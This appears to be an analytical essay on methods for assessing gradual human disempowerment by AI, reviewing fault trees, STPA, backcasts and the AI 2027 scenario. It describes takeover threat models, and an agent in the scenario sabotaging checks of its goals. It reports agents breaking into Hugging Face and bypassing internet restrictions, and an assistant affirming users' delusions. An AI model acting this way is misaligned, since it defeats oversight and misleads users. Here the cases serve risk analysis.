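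Human reactions could reduce the risk by as much as a shared cause increases it. For example, people who lose bargaining power at work may vote for stronger legal protections. If losing influence over the economy lowered the chance of each of the three later losses from 30 percent to 10, and those losses were otherwise independent, the chance of all four would be $0.3 \times 0.1^3$, or 0.03 percent, which is 27 times lower than the independent estimate. The total therefore depends more on whether losing influence in one area provokes or weakens resistance in others than on whether each condition has a 25 or a 35 percent chance.

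### Accidents in which nothing fails

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has a more fundamental objection to methods that trace accidents to failed parts. She argues that accidents can arise from interactions among components that all work as designed. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, their sensors probably produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early.

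*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI: every component in a control loop can work properly while the surrounding conditions still lead to a loss. People could lose influence in a similar way. Suppose an agency's AI system keeps files short by recording only the facts it used in each decision. An appeals office overturns any decision that the file doesn't support, and courts defer to the office as long as it follows its procedure. All three do what their rules require, but nobody can win an appeal on a fact that the AI system treated as irrelevant.

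Someone drawing a fault tree would look for the part that failed and might not find one. They could add the event "files omit facts that appellants need" only if they had already noticed the problem. Starting from the parts doesn't help much either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts consider how each component could fail and then trace the effects forward. In this example, they could check all three institutions and find that each meets its rules.

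Dynamic fault trees answer some of the criticism. Their gates can represent the order of events, standby parts, and one event that triggers several others. Suppose an agency can't recover if its trained staff leave, its backup system closes, and a crisis hits, in that order. An ordinary AND gate counts them in any order. If all six orders are equally likely and only this one is harmful, the ordinary gate overstates the risk sixfold. But a dynamic tree still requires distinct events and some idea of how often they occur. Exact calculations can also become very large, since 20 on/off events have more than a million combinations. And order-sensitive gates wouldn't reveal the problem with the short files.

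Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's work, starts from how a system is controlled instead of how it fails. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. Analysts first identify the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, work out how each control action could become unsafe, and describe scenarios in which that would happen.

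In the benefits example, a court might order the agency to reconsider a claim. The court could fail to issue the order, issue it unnecessarily, issue it too late, or keep it in force too briefly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats timing and duration as especially difficult because AI systems can act much faster than the people who control them. A court might take eighteen months to strike down a rule while the agency's AI system revises its rules every week. The rule may no longer exist by the time the court decides, so the court can lose its influence without anyone having broken anything.

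Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose agents write code, using public documents from real companies and regulators. They found a named authority that could expand an agent's deployment but none that could reduce it. The documents also named nobody as responsible for the power to pause or restrict a system. Reviewers checked individual code changes, but the documents described no check on how far many small changes had together shifted the rules. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the public record and that the companies may have filled them privately.

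It would be easy to repeat this comparison between expanding and reducing authority in government. A city could list, for each AI system it uses, who can give the system more decisions and who can take them back. If any department head can hand over decisions but only the full council can take them back, AI's share of decisions will probably grow, even if no one wants the overall share to increase.

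An STPA analysis still reflects the analyst's assumptions. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make judgments easier to inspect. They limit their study to the company and leave society-wide loss of human agency to a higher level of analysis. A study of the reference end state would have to map courts, voters, employers and suppliers in one control structure, which would give analysts many more opportunities to disagree.

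### Published models of AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for a sudden takeover. It begins with a "seed" AI that improves itself until it is much more intelligent than humans in every respect. The top event occurs only if six conditions all hold: such self-improvement is possible, someone builds a seed AI, containment fails, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting unsafely. The tree also shows where measures such as research review boards could reduce the risk.

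Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the values were too uncertain. In one part of the tree, they were also unsure which kind of gate to use, so they drew one labeled "AND/OR?". That part covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI, including a catch-all for "other" measures. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, the defense fails only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If all four are needed, the defense fails when any one of them fails, which is an OR gate. Suppose each measure independently fails half the time. The defense then fails about 6 percent of the time under the AND gate and about 94 percent under the OR gate, so research on which measures are necessary could matter more than better estimates of each one's failure rate.

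Their top event also excludes the reference end state. In the model, they assume that humanity losing control of its own destiny isn't inherently catastrophic, though they call this position contestable. If people lived comfortably but could no longer change any important decision, their tree would therefore not count this as a catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum thought analyzing this danger was not fundamentally different from analyzing other technological catastrophes. Wisakanto and colleagues call AI a fundamentally different class of hazard, partly because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. They are right about neural networks, but a tree like Barrett and Baum's can still work because it divides a chain of events into conditions, without dividing the network itself. The lack of evidence for those conditions is a problem either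 way.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and possible effects on society. They trace risks forward from the system to society and, according to Jackson and colleagues, also backward from a harm to the features that enable it. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and record their assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

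Probability ranges represent uncertainty better than single numbers, but they widen quickly under an AND gate. If each of the four conditions for disempowerment has a chance between 1 and 10 percent, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all four occur is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. If the conditions can depend on one another in any way, the chance could be anything from zero to 10 percent.

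The framework also assesses one AI system at a time, so it may be poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. If a thousand agencies each bought a reliable system, each system might receive a low risk rating. Assessors are supposed to consider how minor risks combine, but to do that here they would need to know what the other 999 agencies were doing.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that current methods can't accommodate all the variables in AI risk and the changing interactions between them. They focus on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and leave out risks such as the displacement of workers. So their recent research agenda covers only part of what a fault tree for the reference end state would need.

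Sienicki and Sienicki treat disempowerment as a separate outcome. They examine possible pathways to it, including gradual ones that involve no disaster, and the barriers that could interrupt those pathways. They require separate evidence for each transition, so evidence that people are transferring authority to AI does not count as evidence that people can no longer take it back.

They express the total probability of an existential outcome $E$ as

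$$P(E) = P(C)(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C),$$

where $C$ is an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilization and $Q$ is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if that catastrophe occurs. Gradual disempowerment can belong to the last term. Suppose the catastrophe has a 5 percent chance and $Q$ is 80 percent. The first term is then 1 percent. If permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 3 percent chance, the total is 4 percent, and an analyst who considered only catastrophes would miss three-quarters of it.

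Sienicki and Sienicki supply no numbers of their own and don't assume that pathways or safeguards are independent. Safeguards that share institutions, infrastructure or models can fail together, so counting them is less informative than checking what they depend on. As further reasons not to quantify loss of control, Carlucci and colleagues note that there is no established way to break the pathways into measurable steps and that no catastrophic case has happened.

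Even without a total, researchers can measure some of the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating narrower probabilities, such as the chance of detecting a specified danger in time or of restoring a service after a specified disruption. Suppose 40 agencies each try to work for a week without AI in 2027 and 8 of them can't. That measurement would support the 20 percent figure for $A$ in 2027, but not in 2040.

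## The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" read backward

Three conditions in the fault tree for the reference end state, that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, come from Kulveit and colleagues. Each loss was given an invented probability, but the reasons for expecting it were not examined. Working backward from 2050 is one way to check those reasons, because it may reveal steps missing from the original argument.

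### Why institutions serve people

"Gradual Disempowerment" is based on the premise that institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need benefits people more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" points out that about 60 percent of American output has gone to labor for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do those other tasks too, wages stop being the main way that money reaches people, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

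On the state, "Gradual Disempowerment" cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can ignore them more. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. Customs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it, which limited how harmful a lasting custom could be. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most material, a harmful idea could spread without a healthy community to carry it. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in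 the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small.

The losses can also reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for looser rules and advertise to make the change look welcome, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a sincere remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

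### Which way the argument runs

Kulveit and colleagues argue forward from the present. In their sections on the economy, culture and the state, they describe the current arrangement, explain how AI could change it, list the incentives to adopt AI, and then describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. They give no dates of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts a 40 percent chance on humanity gradually ceding control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that ends in extinction. They also leave the question of which thresholds matter to future research, whereas working backward would have required them to propose a few.

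"Gradual Disempowerment" argues forward, but it is still selective. It lists four economic pressures to replace people: competition, the ease of copying AI, lighter regulation of AI than of human workers, and falling investment in human skills. It gives no matching list of reasons to keep people, such as legal liability or patients who insist on a human doctor. It discusses checks on the process mainly to explain why they might fail. An analyst who had assumed the outcome would probably have chosen much the same material.

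### A backcast in five links

The reference end state rules out part of the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment". In the paper's extreme outcome, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, but in the reference end state most people live comfortably. So if wages collapse on this path, redistribution has to succeed. Someone reading the paper forward would probably treat redistribution as a remedy, but here it is one of the steps toward the end state.

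The dates and thresholds below are illustrative.

| When | What has to be true | Decision or threshold | Who could have acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2040 | Neither a new government nor the owners of the AI systems can make AI-run agencies change course, and strikes don't hurt them | AI takes over the last essential service that would stop if its staff refused to work | Parliament, public-sector unions, police and army chiefs, AI companies |
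| 2037 | The state lives mainly on AI profits, and most households live on its payments | Taxes on people's earnings and spending fall below half of revenue | Finance ministry, parliament, voters |
| 2034 | Campaigns to take decisions back no longer win lasting majorities | Most people get their news and political arguments through a few AI assistants | Media regulators, AI companies, users |
| 2031 | Employers replace people faster than people find other paid work | Labor's share of output falls far below 60 percent | Employers, unions, legislators |
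| 2028 | Employers stop training people for work they expect AI to do | Tax and labor law still make a person dearer to employ than an AI system | Legislators, company boards, universities |

Little evidence exists for the 2040 link, because no state has yet run its essential services or its police without people. The link also assumes that owners will let their AI systems act autonomously. If owners kept control, the result would be an oligarchy, which the reference end state excludes. This premise isn't among the six core claims Kulveit and colleagues list, but the blogger thezvi proposes adding it in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, reasoning that owners who insist on approving decisions will lose to those who don't. That is plausible for trading, where speed decides who wins, but less obvious for a benefits agency, which has no rival. Even an owner who lets a system act autonomously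 might keep the power to switch it off.

The evidence for the 2037 link comes from rentier states and is indirect. Many of them were not established democracies before the oil money arrived, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a democracy stops needing its taxpayers. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, though it also taxes its people heavily. Pensioners also complicate the link, because they do little paid work, yet politicians court them for their votes. They have savings and working relatives, so they aren't quite the population that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, but they do suggest that votes can give people some influence even without their labor. If votes alone are enough, the path to disempowerment probably stops at this link.

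*Position* (2026) accepts the link and proposes a token tax, a tax on the use of AI. It argues from the link that governments must pass this tax before they lose all incentive to do so. That deadline seems to apply instead to a law on distributing the revenue, because a government that lived on AI profits would have every reason to collect the tax and less reason to share the proceeds. Legislators would need to settle early how the money reaches people and how hard it is for a later parliament to stop it.

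The 2031 link is the easiest to monitor, but wages could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse before AI can do every task. An official who watched only wages might see good news until it was too late to react. The model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero in a fixed time, so it doesn't help us judge whether that will happen.

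The 2028 link requires only that people expect AI to take over the work. If a firm thinks AI will soon do its accounts, it has less reason to train accountants, and students have less reason to study accounting, even if the AI later disappoints. The shortage of accountants then gives the firm a reason to use AI anyway. Kulveit and colleagues give no figures for this, but training budgets and course enrollments would show it early, while it is still easy to correct.

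The order of the links is a bigger weakness than any one of them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point: distorted values produce bad politics, bad politics produces weak economic regulation, and weak regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts values further. That would put the 2034 link first, and the chain would still reach the same 2050, so the end state gives no reason to prefer either order. But the order affects what to do in 2026. The original order gives priority to training budgets and tax law, while starting with culture gives priority to recommendation algorithms and AI companions. *Memetic Capture* says its order isn't speculative, because recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, but the only support it cites there is a 2014 book chapter on the relevance of algorithms.

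### What researchers have measured in conversations with AI

The best data so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for each of these. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

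| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the AI wrote | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own | None found |

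About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. In a typical severe case, a user suspected that relatives or officials were persecuting them, the assistant emphatically agreed, and the user built a more elaborate theory on that agreement.

These rates are rough. More than 95 percent of the AI model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case rated moderate would count as within one level. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision and never came back to say so. Two of the four authors list Anthropic, which makes Claude, as their affiliation, and the other two also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

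Sharma and colleagues also sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over that time, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the overall increase was gradual, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. They can't say which explanation is right.

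The ratings are more directly relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so a company that trained its assistant simply to please people could unintentionally make the problem worse. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, selecting the answers it scored highly did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

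None of this is yet a claim about society. A woman in the reference end state might know exactly why an agency cut her benefits, judge by her own values that it was wrong, and sue. She would lose, as everyone has for ten years. Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, she isn't disempowered, because her beliefs are accurate and her actions express her values. The definition also mostly leaves out lost skills. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS doesn't count as disempowered, and by the same reasoning a ministry that could no longer draft a budget without AI might not either.

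Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well, less and less of what society produces will match what people want. Researchers could look for this by checking, for example, how well officials' planning decisions match their stated priorities with and without an AI assistant. The conversation data don't include that comparison.

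### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback and no serious opposition. He directs this criticism at Kulveit and colleagues and at a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He calls the underlying fault technological determinism, the habit of treating society as passively shaped by technology. He then describes several processes that he thinks such scenarios neglect.

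A prediction can cause or prevent the event it describes by changing how people act. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails. If enough people believe that AI is about to take control of society, they may stop it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which anticipation of advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development, possibly long before the technology arrives.

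People also organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing a bloc of people who have lost work or autonomy to it.

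Because institutions differ from country to country and early choices can have lasting effects, Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China controls it in yet another way. As an example of a lasting early choice, an 1846 act of Parliament settled which railway gauge Britain would use.

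His last group of processes is psychological. People, and especially children, may become attached to AI companions and defend them. But people often fight to regain a freedom they feel is being taken away, which psychologists call reactance. An assistant that nags or monitors its users could provoke this response.

Some of this is consistent with disempowerment. Attachment, loyalist voters and choices that are hard to undo would all help keep AI-run institutions in place. The machine-breakers also lost, and Jedlička admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He leaves it to later researchers to specify when each process would be decisive.

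He establishes that the path is unlikely to be smooth, but the reference end state doesn't require it to be. There could be riots in 2033 and a general strike in 2035, and people could still have lost their influence by 2040. His critique is a stronger objection to the decade after that, when organized opponents would have to fail every time, even though they could learn from one another's failures and copy whatever worked in a less automated country.

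The backcast also suggests that his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether people's grievances would grow faster than their leverage shrinks. People usually mobilize after they have been hurt, but if AI takes over their work, they lose the power to strike just as they gain a reason to. Opposition in 2031, when hospitals and ports still need their staff, could change the outcome. By 2038, the opposition might be larger and angrier but have no needed labor to withhold. Neither paper estimates how quickly grievances would grow or leverage would shrink.

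### The pauses and the dropped pledge of 2026

Events at AI companies in 2026 offer a first, limited test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

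In February, by contrast, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, however, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

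The pauses partly support Jedlička, because companies slowed down when a danger appeared, and he says the scenarios lack this kind of feedback. The dropped pledge fits Kulveit and colleagues better, since they expect competition to wear down anyone who holds back. Yet Anthropic still paused six months later, even though it had weakened its promise to do so.

Both kinds of event are poor evidence about gradual disempowerment. The companies paused after security incidents that people could notice and date, and the reference end state contains no such incidents. They also paused only the development of new models, so no bank or ministry had to keep its staff, and the models already on sale continued to take over work. A better test would be a rule or contract that kept people in a job for years even though AI could do it more cheaply. Jedlička mentions the Hollywood writers who went on strike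 in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Knowing whether such protections survive several rounds of bargaining would be more informative than any two-week pause.

### How defenders answer

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of the critique. They discuss laws requiring human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against handing over too much, all of which would slow the process. But they expect these to be stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a rule the more it costs them, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. Jedlička could fairly reply that Kulveit and colleagues judge these opposing forces weak without measuring them.

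"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that checks between systems are likely to backfire because influence runs in both directions. A government can regulate a company, but the company can also capture the government. If citizens get more direct power over the state, the state becomes more exposed to whatever is distorting their views. These examples show that checks can fail, but showing that they usually will would require counting the cases in which they held, such as the eventual restrictions on tobacco.

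thezvi, who was responding to earlier doubts, defends the argument more bluntly. Anyone who thinks the world can't coordinate to pause the development of AI, he argues, should expect it to find stopping deployment much harder, because every firm and country that uses AI gains an advantage over those that don't. The pauses of 2026 slightly weaken his starting point, since companies did stop for a while. His comparison still seems right. A handful of companies train the most capable models, while millions of employers decide whether to use them.

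He also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about why people would lose influence over the state. He doubts that taxation matters much, and thinks ordinary people have influence mainly because they could stop working or rebel. If he is right, the 2037 link is unnecessary and the argument depends mostly on the 2040 link. A government trying to block the path would then worry less about where its revenue comes from and more about who staffs the police and the power stations.

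### Sahoo's simulation

Sahoo puts a related argument into equations. Institutions chase whichever crisis gets the most attention, hand decisions to AI because people seem slow, and lose the experts who could have challenged it. Let $C_t$ be people's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year $t$, $D_t$ the share of decisions about resources that institutions make without human deliberation, and $U_t$ a switch that equals 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 if it doesn't. Then

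$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t),$$

with $\delta = 0.08$ and $\alpha = 0.09$ in the main run. A second equation makes delegation rise as capacity falls and as AI amplifies public outrage.

Both terms in the bracket subtract from capacity, so it can never rise. It stays level only if institutions delegate nothing and use their capacity every year. If they delegate a tenth of their decisions and keep their skills in use, capacity still shrinks by 0.8 percent a year and halves in about 86 years. It eventually approaches zero because of the form of the equation, and the rates only determine how quickly.

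Sahoo tested different rates and found that institutions reach the point of no return after 40 to 50 years at the lowest rates and 8 to 12 years at the highest, compared with 15 to 20 in the main run. A decline that started in 2026 would meet the reference end state's 2040 deadline at the highest rates, but not in the main run. Sahoo considers the result robust because every run ended the same way. But every run used an equation in which people can't recover, so no choice of rates could have produced a different ending.

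A small change shows how much depends on this. If institutions delegate everything and never use their own capacity, they lose 17 percent of it a year. About 6 percent is left after 15 years and 2 percent after 20. Now suppose that training restores 5 percentage points of the original capacity each year:

$$C_{t+1} = 0.83\,C_t + 0.05.$$

Capacity then levels off at $0.05/0.17$, or about 29 percent. Whether people could still take back control at that level depends on where the point of no return lies, which the equations don't specify. The equations also stay the same when capacity drops below that point. Sahoo argues separately from the equations that recovery becomes impossible there, because rebuilding expertise would have to compete for money with AI systems that already work.

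The standard mitigations, such as registers where people can contest decisions, fail for the same reason. They can slow the decline but not reverse it. Sahoo writes that they delay the point of no return to 25 to 35 years, but his chart shows it at 25 years, give or take 4. He also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, including protected budgets for prevention and some decisions reserved for human deliberation. The published equation can't produce a recovery, so those reforms must enter the simulation in some other way.

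Jedlička's complaint therefore fits Sahoo much better than it fits Kulveit and colleagues. Outrage is an external input in Sahoo's model, so people can't become alarmed about their own loss of influence and vote for more training. Sahoo acknowledges this limitation and also acknowledges that smooth equations can't represent revolutions or sudden changes of regime.

The evidence for the rates is weak too. Sahoo supports the claim that unused skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month by citing a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. He also checks the model against the US federal budget, and finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. He says these sums were about 86 and 52 percent of all federal spending, but that would put the whole budget below $180 billion, and the government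 spends trillions. The percentages may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the decline is real, most of it happened before agencies had AI systems to delegate to.

Researchers could estimate the missing recovery rate from agencies that outsourced a function and later took it back. If a transport department could rebuild a competent engineering team in three years after contracting out the work for ten, the 5 points a year in the modified equation would be too pessimistic. If most such attempts failed, that would be some evidence for Sahoo's ending.

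## A scenario written forward

A backcast always reaches its end state, as does a simulation in which people can't recover, but a scenario written forward from the present, one period at a time, may not. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. They meant it as a prediction, and readers can now compare its first dated events with what happened.

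### How they wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that when they reached 2027 they would pause, run war games, and use ideas from the games to decide what came next.

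In one game, players had advanced AI design a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then trust a treaty more easily, because they could question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking it. The president also used the device to test officials' loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors. Reasoning forward can therefore also turn up causes that a team had overlooked, though nobody knows yet whether lie detectors would really have these effects.

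Their prior beliefs still shaped the story, as Eli Lifland, a co-author, discusses in a podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. His estimate had moved later by the time they published, but they mostly kept the dates because shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. On the big questions, such as whether AI systems would develop goals their developers didn't intend, they wrote what they thought most likely. People with other expectations could have followed the same procedure and described a different outcome for 2030.

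### The vote in October 2027

The scenario's two endings branch from one decision. By October 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person and shows signs of sabotaging work meant to check its goals. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

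In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. AI systems have effectively taken control by the end of the year, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer kind of AI, and people remain in control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first. They found the slowdown ending harder because they were trying to get to a good outcome from a difficult situation. The slowdown ending is partly a backcast, because they had fixed the starting point and the outcome and had to find a path between them. Lifland told Filan that they spent a while on a version in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the necessary geopolitics seem realistic. So writers who assume an ending can still discover that they have no good path to it, if they are willing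 to admit it. The only test here was the writers' own sense of what is realistic, and a group with more faith in diplomacy might have been satisfied sooner.

The team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, works toward a chosen outcome throughout. Published by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, it describes what the team thinks should happen: the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the means, which include slower research, more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries. One reader commented that the plan seems to assume that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, an assumption that is easy to let in when the outcome requires it.

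The October vote is an unusually clear decision point because it has a date, the ten voters have heard what is at stake, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. None of the five links in the backcast from 2050 is as clear. An employer who stops training accountants in 2028 isn't choosing whether people keep their influence, and no single employer could prevent the outcome by continuing to train them.

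Reading *AI 2027* backward from the vote leads to an earlier, more mundane decision about security spending. The committee is afraid to slow down because the competitor is so close. The competitor is close partly because Chinese spies stole an earlier OpenBrain model in February 2027, and they succeeded because the company's defenses couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service. In early 2026, defenses that strong were still a long way off. Reading backward might therefore lead an official to spend money on security a year and a half before the vote, rather than prepare for the vote itself.

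The race ending also briefly resembles the reference end state. In 2029, leaders and managers go through the motions of their jobs, everyone else lives on a luxurious basic income, and political institutions are too captured to resist. This lasts about two and a half years instead of ten. But Lifland puts the chance that such AI systems would kill everyone at less than 50 percent. If they let people live, this arrangement could continue until 2050 and would match most of the reference end state, except that hardly anyone in the story tries to get a decision reversed. The five-link backcast started from an argument about gradual loss, so it contains no path in which a fast, deliberate takeover happens behind working institutions.

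### How the early steps have turned out

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the project's own scenario predictions for 2025 with what happened. Overall, the quantitative measures moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
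| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over the others | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall score depends on the averaging method. The team averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less central. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75 percent. The prediction about how long a coding task AI can complete is also ambiguous, because progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of the team's forecasting model but at only 66 percent of the pace on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

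In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. AI Futures Project is tracking both figures, but guesses that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be sure whether the predicted surge in AI's abilities will begin in 2027.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project calculates that at 65 percent of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing power slows as the group expects. At the direct average of 75 percent, and without that slowdown, the range is roughly August 2027 to December 2028.

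These grades don't show which ending is more likely. The two endings share every step before the October vote, so anything that happens before then fits both equally well. The grades also don't cover the AI systems' goals, which the race ending depends on most. As a reader commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, nobody can grade a claim that a model was safe until something goes seriously wrong.

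Even the dates are less certain than a single percentage suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI much later. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", placed some events too late. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the later scenario to make it more engaging, praises the earlier one's accuracy but notes that the United States restricted chip exports, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, years sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted.

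A scenario written forward is at least easy to correct. By early 2026, the gap between the American companies was smaller than the scenario had assumed, so the AI Futures Project wrote a new branch, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. An analyst who backcasts can also update the early steps, but must keep the same imagined end state.

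### Experiments on planning forward and backward

Psychologists have compared planning forward with planning backward, but for personal goals. In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) had some people plan the steps toward a goal in chronological order and others start from the goal and plan in reverse. KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* reports five studies with about 300 university students.

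People who planned backward were more motivated, expected more strongly to reach the goal, and felt less time pressure. They also did better on work related to the goal. Park and colleagues attribute the extra motivation to seeing the necessary tasks more clearly, especially when the goal was complex to plan.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests another reason. Someone who starts from the goal assumes they reached it, while someone who starts from the present has to think about what might stop them. If so, the students' higher expectations look a lot like the explanation effect.

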